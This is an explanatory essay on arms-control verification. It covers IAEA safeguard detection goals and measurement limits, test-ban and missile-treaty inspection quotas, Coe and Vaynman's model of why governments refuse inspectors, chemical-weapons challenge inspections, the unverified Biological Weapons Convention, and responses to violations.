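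This equipment is useful only if it keeps working. *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds*, a presentation by Sokolski for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), an American research organisation that he directs, cites an internal IAEA audit from 2005. The audit found that cameras had gone dark for more than 30 hours on 12 occasions over six years. The IAEA learned of these blackouts only when inspectors visited to download the recordings, which they had to do every 90 days.

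When inspectors find a broken seal or a gap in a recording, they go back and measure the material to determine whether any is missing, because neither sign proves theft. In 1983 the IAEA had no satisfactory way to calculate how much seals and cameras added to the chance of detection, so its 90–95% figure could cover only detection through material accounting.

### Why a 1% error is too much at a large plant

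Reprocessing plants, which chemically separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, are the hardest to inspect. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1% in a reprocessing plant's plutonium balance, compared with 0.2% for uranium at an enrichment plant. These figures date from the 1970s, but the IAEA still lists them. The 1% is a standard deviation, so about a third of balances will be off by more than that even when no plutonium has been diverted.

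Cochran considers a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1% of the fuel is plutonium, so 800 kg of plutonium passes through, and a 1% error in measuring it is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. If inspectors set the alarm so that an honest operator triggers it 5% of the time, and the errors follow a bell curve, the theft of 8 kg over the year triggers it only about 26% of the time. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, so the error is 80 kg and the same theft triggers the alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more often than honest operation does. At a plant that size, inspectors relying on the annual balance alone would have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it were over 260 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities.

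With a 1% error, accounting can reach the one-quantity goal only if less than about 240 kg of plutonium passes through between stock-takings.

More frequent balances make a sudden theft easier to detect. If the large plant could do a balance every month, the error in each would be under 7 kg, and inspectors would have about a one in three chance of noticing if 8 kg were taken in one month. In 1983 the IAEA was studying one such method, near-real-time accountancy, which estimates the stock from the plant's own instruments while it runs. But a thief can spread the 8 kg over the year, and some errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, recur every month and don't average out.

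The IAEA adjusted some of its detection goals to allow for the limits of measurement. At a few plants making low-enriched fuel, it aimed to detect the loss of up to five significant quantities instead of one, because it thought a target nobody could meet was unreasonable. It pointed out that the stolen uranium would still need to be enriched, or irradiated in a reactor, which would give inspectors another chance to detect the theft. This argument is reasonable for low-enriched uranium, but it doesn't apply to reprocessing, whose product is already plutonium. At some of the larger plants, the IAEA kept inspectors on site continuously to follow the material as it moved.

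### Many small thefts

A government could also take less than a significant quantity from each of many plants. Random sampling still works surprisingly well against this if the material comes as items. Suppose there are 16 stores like the one above, and the government empties one container in each. If inspectors check 171 containers in every store, or 2,736 in total, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 16 emptied containers.

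The same trick works much better at bulk plants. Suppose each of 16 plants measures its material just accurately enough to give inspectors a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg. If the government takes half a kilogram from each, or 8 kg in total, the loss is too small to show in any single balance. If inspectors add the 16 balances together, the measurement errors also add up, so the chance of detection is still only about 20%.

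To close this gap, inspectors would need to notice the loss of very small amounts at every plant, which no accounting system can do. So they would have to watch staff, doors and vehicles constantly, much as a country's own security forces guard nuclear material against thieves. The IAEA judged in 1983 that this would be "a politically unacceptable inspection regime". It also thought the threat very hypothetical, because the government would need the cooperation of many operators and their staff, any of whom might talk. That reasoning seems right for a country with dozens of private plants, but it is less reassuring when one state agency runs them all.

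### From uniform rules to state-level plans

Between 1988 and 1995 the IAEA worked its goals into the Safeguards Criteria, which listed the checks that inspectors should carry out at each type of plant and how often. The Criteria assumed that any country might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, so they set the same checks for every country with the same kind of plant. After the 1991 discovery of undeclared plants in Iraq, the IAEA began moving towards planning safeguards for each country as a whole.

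Planners now start by listing the technically plausible routes by which a country could get one significant quantity in metal form. One route is to divert used fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant, and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. For each step, planners set an objective and a performance target, such as a required chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time. They choose inspections to meet these targets, taking into account the country's nuclear industry, the quality of its accounting, its cooperation with inspectors and a few other factors, but they are not supposed to consider whether its government wants a bomb.

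The old goal of 90–95% therefore no longer applies everywhere, and the 2022 glossary has no general figure to replace it. The IAEA mentions a 50% chance of detecting missing items in a check of unused fuel, but only as an example.

A lower detection target for each step can make sense when a route has several steps. If there are three steps and inspectors independently have a 50% chance of detecting each, they have an 87.5% chance of detecting at least one. But if the last step takes place at a hidden site where they have no chance of detecting it, the overall chance falls to 75%, and any warning has to come from the first two steps.

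The IAEA inspects a country more lightly once it concludes that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Hiroshima for Peace reported in 2023 that the IAEA had reached this conclusion for 72 countries. Sokolski says that visits to an ordinary power reactor then drop from four a year to one. The reasoning is that a government without a reprocessing plant can do little with used fuel. Roberts worries that a government could earn the lighter inspections first and cheat afterwards. To earn them, it would have to open more of its nuclear industry to inspectors, which makes this an awkward but possible way to hide a weapons programme.

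State-level planning also directs effort more sensibly than equal treatment does, but outsiders find it harder to judge. *A Four-Dimensional Picture of Nuclear Safeguards and Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) points out that national regulators and plant operators could read the old Criteria, whereas the IAEA doesn't share its state-level plans, even with the state concerned, and some governments object. The secrecy may keep a violator guessing about where inspectors will look, but other governments have to trust that the plan is good enough, and the IAEA gives up some of the deterrence that comes from announcing a plan and sticking to it.

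### Are the goals strict enough?

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, has argued that the IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. NPEC has taken up his argument and also commissioned Roberts's study, so these critics are not entirely independent of one another.

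The factor of eight comes from the extreme case, in which, by the NRDC's estimates, a technically advanced country could make a small bomb, with the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, from 1 kg of plutonium. A country with low technical capability that wanted a 20,000-tonne bomb, roughly as powerful as the wartime bombs, would need 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of highly enriched uranium. By that measure, the IAEA's figures are too high by about a third for plutonium and a half for uranium. The IAEA conceded in 1983 that countries with highly sophisticated techniques could make a bomb with much less, but treated them as special cases because they already had nuclear weapons.

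The choice of goal makes a large difference to the workload. In the store with 1,000 containers, a 95% chance of detection takes 171 checks for a goal of 8 kg, 221 for 6 kg and 777 for 1 kg. Lowering the goal from 8 kg to 6 kg would add only 50 checks, and it's hard to see a good technical reason against it. A goal of 1 kg would mean checking most of the store. At a large reprocessing plant, accounting can't detect even 8 kg.

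Cochran's argument about time is much stronger. He accepts the IAEA's estimate that making weapon parts from metal takes 7–10 days, and he supports it with the example of the Hiroshima bomb, for which Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts in nine days or less. A detection goal of one month is therefore too long. A government that took the metal just after a monthly inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. If inspections came at random, with a one in 30 chance each day, the chance of one within ten days would be only about 29%. Raising that to 90% would take an inspection every five days on average.

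Even this would detect the theft without leaving time to respond. Cochran notes that the IAEA's staff would have to write a report for its governing board, and the board would have to go to the UN Security Council, before diplomacy could start. He thinks both the month and the 7–10 days are far too short for that.

He also thinks the longer deadlines are unsafe for some countries. The deadline of one to three months for used fuel assumes that a government has to reprocess it. A government that already has a reprocessing plant may be able to divert separated plutonium from it, which shortens the time to days or weeks. A government without one could try to build a small, crude plant in secret. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, which estimated that such a plant could be running four to six months after construction began and could produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about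 a week later.

In a table of the IAEA's goals, Sokolski concludes that "timely detection is not possible" for plutonium and highly enriched uranium as metal, and for fresh fuel containing plutonium. He concludes the same for used fuel and low-enriched uranium in any country with a declared or secret plant that can turn them into weapon material.

The IAEA had answered part of this in 1983. It doubted that a government would seize a large amount of material at once, since the next stock-taking would reveal the theft and the government could lawfully leave the treaty instead. It thought theft in small amounts over years was more likely, and detecting that doesn't require a deadline of days. The conversion times also assume that a government has finished all its other preparations unnoticed, but those preparations give inspectors and foreign intelligence services more chances to find out. The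 consequences a government would face after the bomb was ready may still deter it.

These replies make a sudden dash for a bomb less likely, but they don't create any warning time if one happens. The IAEA admitted this when it wrote that more countries would become able to attempt a dash as the technology spread. The IAEA's own conversion times are enough to show that the critics are right on this point.

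Sokolski would tolerate a false-alarm rate above 5%, which would help at some plants. At the pilot reprocessing plant, a 20% rate would increase the chance of detecting an 8 kg theft from 26% to 56%. At the plant ten times larger, the chance would rise from 6% to only 23%, which is little better than sounding the alarm at random. His more useful proposal is to separate what inspectors can safeguard, in the sense of giving timely warning, from what they can only monitor, and to require military standards of physical security for the latter. Guards would protect the material from thieves, but they work for the government, so they wouldn't stop the government from taking it. The warning would lengthen only if countries held less weapon-ready material. If a country has only used fuel and low-enriched uranium, and no plant that can turn them into weapon material, even Sokolski's table leaves room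 for timely detection.

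## Negotiating how much inspectors may see

Inspectors can meet a detection goal only if the inspected government lets them in. Governments bargain over which sites and materials inspectors may check, how often they may visit, how much notice they must give, who the inspectors are, what the hosts may cover up, and what entitles inspectors to return. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of inspections. The United States asked for seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered three.

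### Three inspections or seven

Because seismometers couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* reports that in August 1960 the Soviet Union answered an American suggestion of 20 visits a year with an offer of three, then withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". In a letter to President Kennedy in December 1962, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to accept inspections again, but only two or three, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By February 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to seven.

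An article in War on the Rocks describes both numbers, neither of which came from seismology, as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in March 1963 that better seismology was making the American demand look unwarranted.

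As a rough calculation, suppose that one of 50 unexplained tremors in a year is a secret test and that inspectors choose at random which ones to visit. Three visits would give a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven would give 14%. By the deterrence condition, three visits would deter a government only if its gain from an undetected test was less than about a sixteenth of its loss if caught, and seven only if the gain was less than about a sixth of the loss. Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but either number of visits would still leave doubt.

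Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought that restricting where some inspections took place could break the deadlock. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he pointed out that 38% of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kuril Islands and 35% in Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. One of his ideas was to accept Khrushchev's three inspections anywhere in the country and add three that could be used only in the Kurils and southern Kamchatka. He thought this would deter about as well as six inspections anywhere. His estimate is reasonable because six inspections shared out in proportion to earthquakes would put an average of 4.4 in those two areas and 1.6 in the rest of the country, and his plan allowed the same split.

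Wiesner recommended a five-year version, with 15 inspections for the whole country and 10 for the Kurils area, and annual limits of four and three respectively. The Americans could then have had their seven visits in some years, while Khrushchev could have said that he had conceded only three a year for the country as a whole. But if inspectors used four of the 15 in each of the first three years, they would have only three left for the fourth year and none for the fifth. Dresher had analysed this weakness of fixed quotas.

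The two sides never agreed on a number of inspections. In April, the American and British ambassadors proposed a fixed total over seven years, believed to be 30, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* in Papers Past. On 2 July, Khrushchev suggested leaving underground tests out of the treaty, which would make inspections unnecessary. The treaty signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground.

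### When inspections could help an attacker

Wiesner's plan relied on some visits being less dangerous to the Soviet Union than others. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) build a general theory on this point. An arms race costs both sides money that they could save by agreeing to stop. People usually attribute the lack of agreements to the fear of cheating, which a government could dispel by letting the other side look. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments often refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that would help the inspecting side in a war.

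In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other may inspect it. During each period, the secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, inspectors detect it with probability τ, which rises with their access. Let S be what the two sides together save by having a deal instead of a conflict, G what the cheat gains by arming successfully instead of facing punishment, and k the cost of the attempt. Leaving out a small discount for the future, a deal can deter cheating if

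(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the largest reward for compliance that the inspecting state could withdraw, multiplied by the chance that the cheating comes to light. (Successful cheating always comes to light in the model, because the newly armed state wants others to know.)

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 100. A war now would leave the inspecting state with 80 and the inspected state with 10, and would destroy the other 10. If the inspected state armed first, it could expect 70. Each attempt to arm costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success. S is 10 and G is 60, so inspectors need at least a 44% chance of detecting each attempt, provided they learn nothing militarily useful.

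If the inspectors do learn something useful, the deal also has to be safe for the inspected state. That state could throw the inspectors out and arm openly, which in this example is worth about 15 to it, so it has to get at least that much from a deal. This leaves at most 85 for the inspecting state. If what the inspectors learn would let their own government expect more than 85 from an attack, it will prefer attacking to keeping the deal, and the inspected state won't let the inspectors in. No deal is possible when deterring cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely give.

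Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections reveal nothing militarily useful, a deal is always possible, however tempting the weapon. This differs from the earlier finding that no inspectorate can deter a government whose gain is large enough, because Coe and Vaynman allow the inspecting state to offer concessions in return for compliance and assume that inspectors with enough access could detect any cheating at once. The assumption about detection may hold for a missile base, but at a large reprocessing plant, measurement error alone can hide several bombs' worth of plutonium.

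Their best evidence that governments fear inspectors for this reason comes from Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the Special Security Office, which hid the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

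Britain had a similar worry between the world wars. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had run down, and ministers thought that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend France. The great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They never agreed to limit armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspectors.

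Iraq fits the model imperfectly. In the model, each side knows the other's stakes, but American officials largely failed to see how dangerous inspections were for Saddam and took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. The trade-off explains why Iraq refused, but the war also came from this misreading, which isn't part of the model. Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races they study account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share makes the cases important, but it doesn't mean that fear of inspectors caused all of that spending.

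Other scholars think governments often want different things from arms control. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that they use it to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or reduce the risk of war. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that hostile governments will ever limit the weapons they think critical to their goals. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government that wants superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, so a deal could still leave both sides better off. This holds in theory, but few leaders would concede in advance what a rival might win in a war. Vaynman adds in a later book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can also make an agreement possible, sometimes with light monitoring and sometimes with intensive verification.

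### Telling military from civilian use

How much access inspectors need, and how much they learn, depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and industry use them. Inspectors need closer access to detect a violation when the two kinds of use look alike, and they see more that is unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

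Vaynman and Volpe applied these two tests to 24 military technologies. Some technologies changed over time, so there are 29 cases.

| | Few, specialised uses | Uses throughout the armed forces or industry |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites (2 cases) | Inspectors may see too much: warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles (16 cases) |
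| Military use hard to recognise | Close inspection needed but tolerable: nuclear and chemical technology (6 cases) | "Dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology (5 cases) |

In the "dead zone", inspectors need close access that governments have strong reasons to refuse. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Satellites had moved into the dead zone by the late 1970s. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell what most Soviet satellites were for, and the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit did not rely on inspections. By the late 1970s the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or wreck it, and both armed forces and businesses relied on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban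 would be impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets were larger and still launched from open pads. The two governments then limited their missiles without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it mainly to the change in the rockets. The second explanation seems stronger here, because American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch sites by 1962 but couldn't show what the rockets were for.

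Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses outside power stations and bombs, so inspectors learn little about a country's other military forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets. They raised no wider military objection, and they thought inspections might help by showing Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

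The classification is less convincing for chemical and biological weapons. Vaynman and Volpe describe both as weapons for specialised military units, with related civilian technology used throughout the economy. Yet they count chemical technology as specialised because its military role is narrow, and put modern biotechnology in the dead zone. If they had given more weight to how widely civilians use chemical technology, it would be in the dead zone too, and the existing inspections of chemical plants would count against the theory. So something besides these two features must help explain why the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological weapons treaty doesn't.

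Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, mainly because checking for military use would mean examining the inner workings of AI systems. According to the article in War on the Rocks, monitoring computing power is somewhat more promising, since a large cluster of chips is a physical installation that needs electricity and cooling.

### Strategic points in nuclear plants

The IAEA's model agreement of 1970, INFCIRC/153, addressed worries like West Germany's. In a routine inspection, inspectors may go only to "strategic points". These are places, such as a measuring tank or a storeroom door, where the IAEA can get all the information it normally needs to account for the material. The IAEA chooses them by studying the plant's design. If the inspectors can measure everything that enters and leaves a secret process, they don't have to see the process. A government can also require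 the IAEA to study especially sensitive design information on the government's own premises.

The agreement limits the amount of inspection as well. For a plant that handles plutonium, the maximum routine effort in a year is

30 × √E person-days

where E is the stock or the annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger, with a minimum allowance of one and a half person-years. A plant with 400 kg could get up to 600 person-days, and one with 8,000 kg about 2,700. The allowance per kilogram falls from 1.5 days to a third of a day. This makes sense for a store, where a random sample needn't grow in proportion to the stock. It makes less sense for reprocessing, where the largest plants are also the hardest to measure. In an ordinary reactor the limit is a sixth of a person-year, or 50 days.

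Inspectors normally have to give 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. They can make some routine visits unannounced. The government may send its own people along, as long as they don't delay the inspectors.

Governments also have a say in who inspects them. The IAEA proposes each inspector by name and nationality, and the government has 30 days to accept or refuse. IAEA officials listed this among their practical problems in 1983, but for the inspected government it is a reasonable precaution. After the CIA's use of the teams in Iraq, a government has good reason to ask who employs an inspector. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate can avoid the trade-off if it reports only whether a government has complied, but both sides have to trust it to keep everything else secret.

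If the information from routine visits isn't enough, the IAEA can ask for a special inspection, which may go beyond the strategic points. The government has to agree to the extra access, although the IAEA's board can call on it to act without delay if the matter is urgent. Asking for a special inspection publicly reveals that the IAEA has doubts about a particular country, so officials will hesitate to do it on weak evidence. The Additional Protocol, which governments have adopted since 1997, gives inspectors wider access without a special inspection.

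### Quotas and a factory gate

The treaties on American and Soviet missiles gave each side its own inspectors and a yearly quota of visits that needed no justification. The first was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The launchers for these missiles could move at night and evade satellites, so both governments thought they needed inspectors.

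American negotiators began by demanding inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and the Americans gradually realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own weapons plants either. Coe and Vaynman recount that the CIA even recommended doing without inspections. From 1986 the United States sought narrower inspections and proposed close monitoring of a single missile factory.

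The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, had made the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much the same from outside. American inspectors stayed at the gate, where they could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. They had a sensor that could distinguish the two missiles without revealing how the permitted one worked, so they never needed to enter the workshops. Soviet inspectors watched the gate of a plant at Magna, Utah.

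Elsewhere, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year to listed sites for the first three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. All inspections stopped after 13 years, partly to limit what each side could learn about the other's forces. The American government accepted that the Soviets could still hide some violations. For instance, the monitors at Votkinsk would have missed a secret factory elsewhere, though to gain much from it the Soviets would also have had to train crews and deploy the missiles out of sight of satellites.

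The cleverer design only partly explains why Soviet leaders came to accept inspections that their generals had described as a threat to the country. Memoirs and Politburo records show that the leaders had decided the generals were resisting mostly to hide waste and incompetence. So the danger that a government sees in inspections depends partly on whom it asks.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, up to 10 of them at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and up to eight at other sites, such as storage depots. The treaty included no permanent factory monitoring. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front end so the inspectors could count the warheads, each under a cover that hid its design.

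If one missile in ten carried more warheads than Russia had declared, even ten random visits in a year would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one such missile. Inspectors could visit without accusing Russia of anything, and Russia couldn't predict which missile they would choose. But the visits depended on Russia's continued consent. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

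### Chemical plants and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to cover an industry far larger than the nuclear one. Governments declare the plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations. The rules are strictest for chemicals with few peaceful uses.

| Chemicals | Example | Plants declared above (per year) | Plants inspected above (per year) | Notice |
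|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin | 100 g | 100 g | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2: some peaceful use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, used in making plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes for most | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

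This puts the most effort where a plant is closest to a weapon. The convention also caps the burden on a country with a large industry. In the last two groups combined, the OPCW may carry out at most three inspections a year plus 5% of the country's declared plant sites, up to a limit of 20. In a country with 100 such sites, that allows eight inspections a year, so an average plant would be inspected less than once every 12 years. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention recorded 22 inspections in 2023 across all types of plant.

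A government that wanted to make nerve gas could do so at an undeclared plant, which routine inspectors would not visit. The convention therefore lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse.

The accusing government sends its request, with its reasons, to the head of the OPCW and to the Executive Council, which has 41 member governments. The council has 12 hours to block the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Blocking it takes three quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead. This rule favours inspectors much more than one requiring a majority to approve each visit, because the host's allies would have to gather 31 votes in 12 hours to stop an inspection.

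The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host at least 12 hours' warning before the team reaches the country. The team and the host may then negotiate the boundary of the site, and the host can keep the inspectors outside it for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. With the 12 hours' warning, that makes five days, the same as the notice for a routine visit to a phosgene plant. Inspectors can watch the exits once they reach the boundary, so the host would find it harder to remove a reactor vessel than to clean it, although chemists can often find traces after cleaning.

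Once inside, the team has up to 84 hours to inspect the site under rules called managed access. The host may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose some rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If only one of 40 rooms holds evidence and the inspectors choose 10, they have a 25% chance of picking it. A host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it has complied. An observer from the accusing government may also attend, but the host decides how much the observer sees.

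### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

There is no public record of any government requesting a challenge inspection from 1997 to October 2026, even though not every government has complied. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that in May 2026 OPCW inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions hidden by Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria. Syria had declared 26 sites connected with its chemical weapons. In January, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, the OPCW had information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved.

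Governments that believed Syria was cheating could have asked to see some of those places years earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have done so in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, instead of launching airstrikes a week later. The article questions the choice of one target, and an inspection might have shown what was there. But the allies wanted immediate punishment, and an inspection would have taken days and could not have punished anyone.

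The risk of finding nothing is more likely to be the main obstacle to an inspection than the council vote. The inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote to stop it. Suppose a government is 90% sure that a site is in violation, and an inspection would find the evidence half the time. If inspectors find nothing, the government should still be about 82% sure. But the accused can now cite a clean report from an international body, and the accuser has lost credibility and perhaps revealed a spy or a satellite's capabilities by making the request. Managed access and the five-day delay both make it more likely that inspectors will find nothing. The accused could also retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's own military sites.

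The convention also lets governments take the gentler steps of questioning each other and asking the council to help get an answer. In October 2021, 45 governments used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. According to TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons*, Russia had asked the OPCW to send experts, but they didn't go because Russia's conditions were stricter than other countries'. In October 2026, the British government again accused Russia of repeatedly using chemical weapons and called on Sudan to complete its own investigation into allegations there, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Challenge inspections are poorly suited to poisonings and battlefield use, because the evidence is mostly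 in the victims and at the scene, and the accuser may not know which laboratory to name.

The right to demand an inspection may keep some of its value even if no one uses it, because a government planning a secret plant can't be certain that no one will demand to see it. But each year without a challenge gives that government more reason to think the chance is close to zero. The missile treaties avoided this problem because their inspectors came every year, whether or not anyone suspected a violation. A chemical treaty could do the same with a small quota of short-notice visits to undeclared sites. Because the visits would be random, they wouldn't count as accusations. Many governments would probably still refuse, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give.

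### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. A government that suspects another of cheating can consult that government or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The technology is part of the reason. The IAEA noted in 1983 that inspectors can detect and measure most nuclear materials much more easily than poison gases or bacteria. Bacteria also multiply, so a government could keep a tiny, legal sample and later grow a dangerous amount from it. There is no obvious biological equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium, and there are no accounting records that would show a loss. Checking the equipment doesn't help much either, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. Politics mattered too, because the United States had given up its biological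 weapons in 1969 and many officials at the time thought such weapons had little military value. They therefore saw less need to open their own laboratories to inspectors for the sake of verification.

This looked much less sensible after the Soviet Union turned out to have run a huge secret programme while it was a member. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add verification, and by 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a full draft. It would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, including those working on defences against germ weapons. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen sites among them to check the declarations, and members could have asked for an investigation if they suspected a violation.

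The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the protocol wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would endanger American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. These objections amount to Coe and Vaynman's condition for no deal, which is that inspectors would see too little to deter cheating but too much to be safe. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks.

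The first objection was serious, because a visit to a declared vaccine plant reveals little about an undeclared laboratory, and a government could clean its equipment before inspectors came. But chemical plants pose the same problems, and the United States had accepted inspections there. Random visits would at least have made it riskier to use a declared plant as cover. The talks also had problems besides the refusal. Negotiators had been quarrelling over confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, and some developing countries wanted the controls on biological equipment relaxed in return for accepting verification.

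In December 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention took up verification again as part of a new working group on strengthening the treaty. They hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain what the system would examine or who would give it access. The convention still has no standing verification system.

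## Responding to violations: what regimes caught, missed and punished

In January 1961, Foreign Affairs published "After Detection—What?" by the American strategist Fred Iklé. Diplomats were arguing about how many inspections a nuclear test ban needed, and Iklé thought they were neglecting what would happen after an inspector found evidence of a violation. A government that expects to get caught may still cheat if it thinks it can talk other governments out of responding or withstand their response.

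Fred Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, written at RAND, argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He made the same case a year later in "After Detection—What?". Brad Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts how Iklé rated the possible consequences in that article. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought economic and political sanctions would worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might give them up to protect a policy it cared about more.

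The injured country could also rearm until it restored the military balance that existed before the agreement. But a violator that expects only this response has nothing to lose, because it gains an advantage if inspectors miss the violation and returns to the old balance if they catch it. Iklé summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the deterrence condition, the loss from being caught is then zero, so the detection probability needed rises to 100%. A penalty equal to a third of the gain from undetected cheating would lower it only to 75%.

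Iklé concluded that the injured side had to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. To do so, the injured side would have to make a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. A government thinking of cheating can see that punishing it would also burden the injured side.

### From an anomaly to the Security Council

Most anomalies in nuclear accounts are mistakes, so the IAEA starts by asking the government for an explanation. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the IAEA's Director General reports to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member governments. The Board can find a country in non-compliance by a simple majority. Under the model agreement of 1970, the Board can report a country merely because the IAEA cannot verify that nothing is missing.

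The IAEA's founding Statute requires the Board to call on the government to remedy the violation and to report the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical aid, ask for the return of materials the IAEA supplied, and suspend the country's membership privileges. Harsher penalties have to come from governments acting on their own or from the Security Council, where a resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

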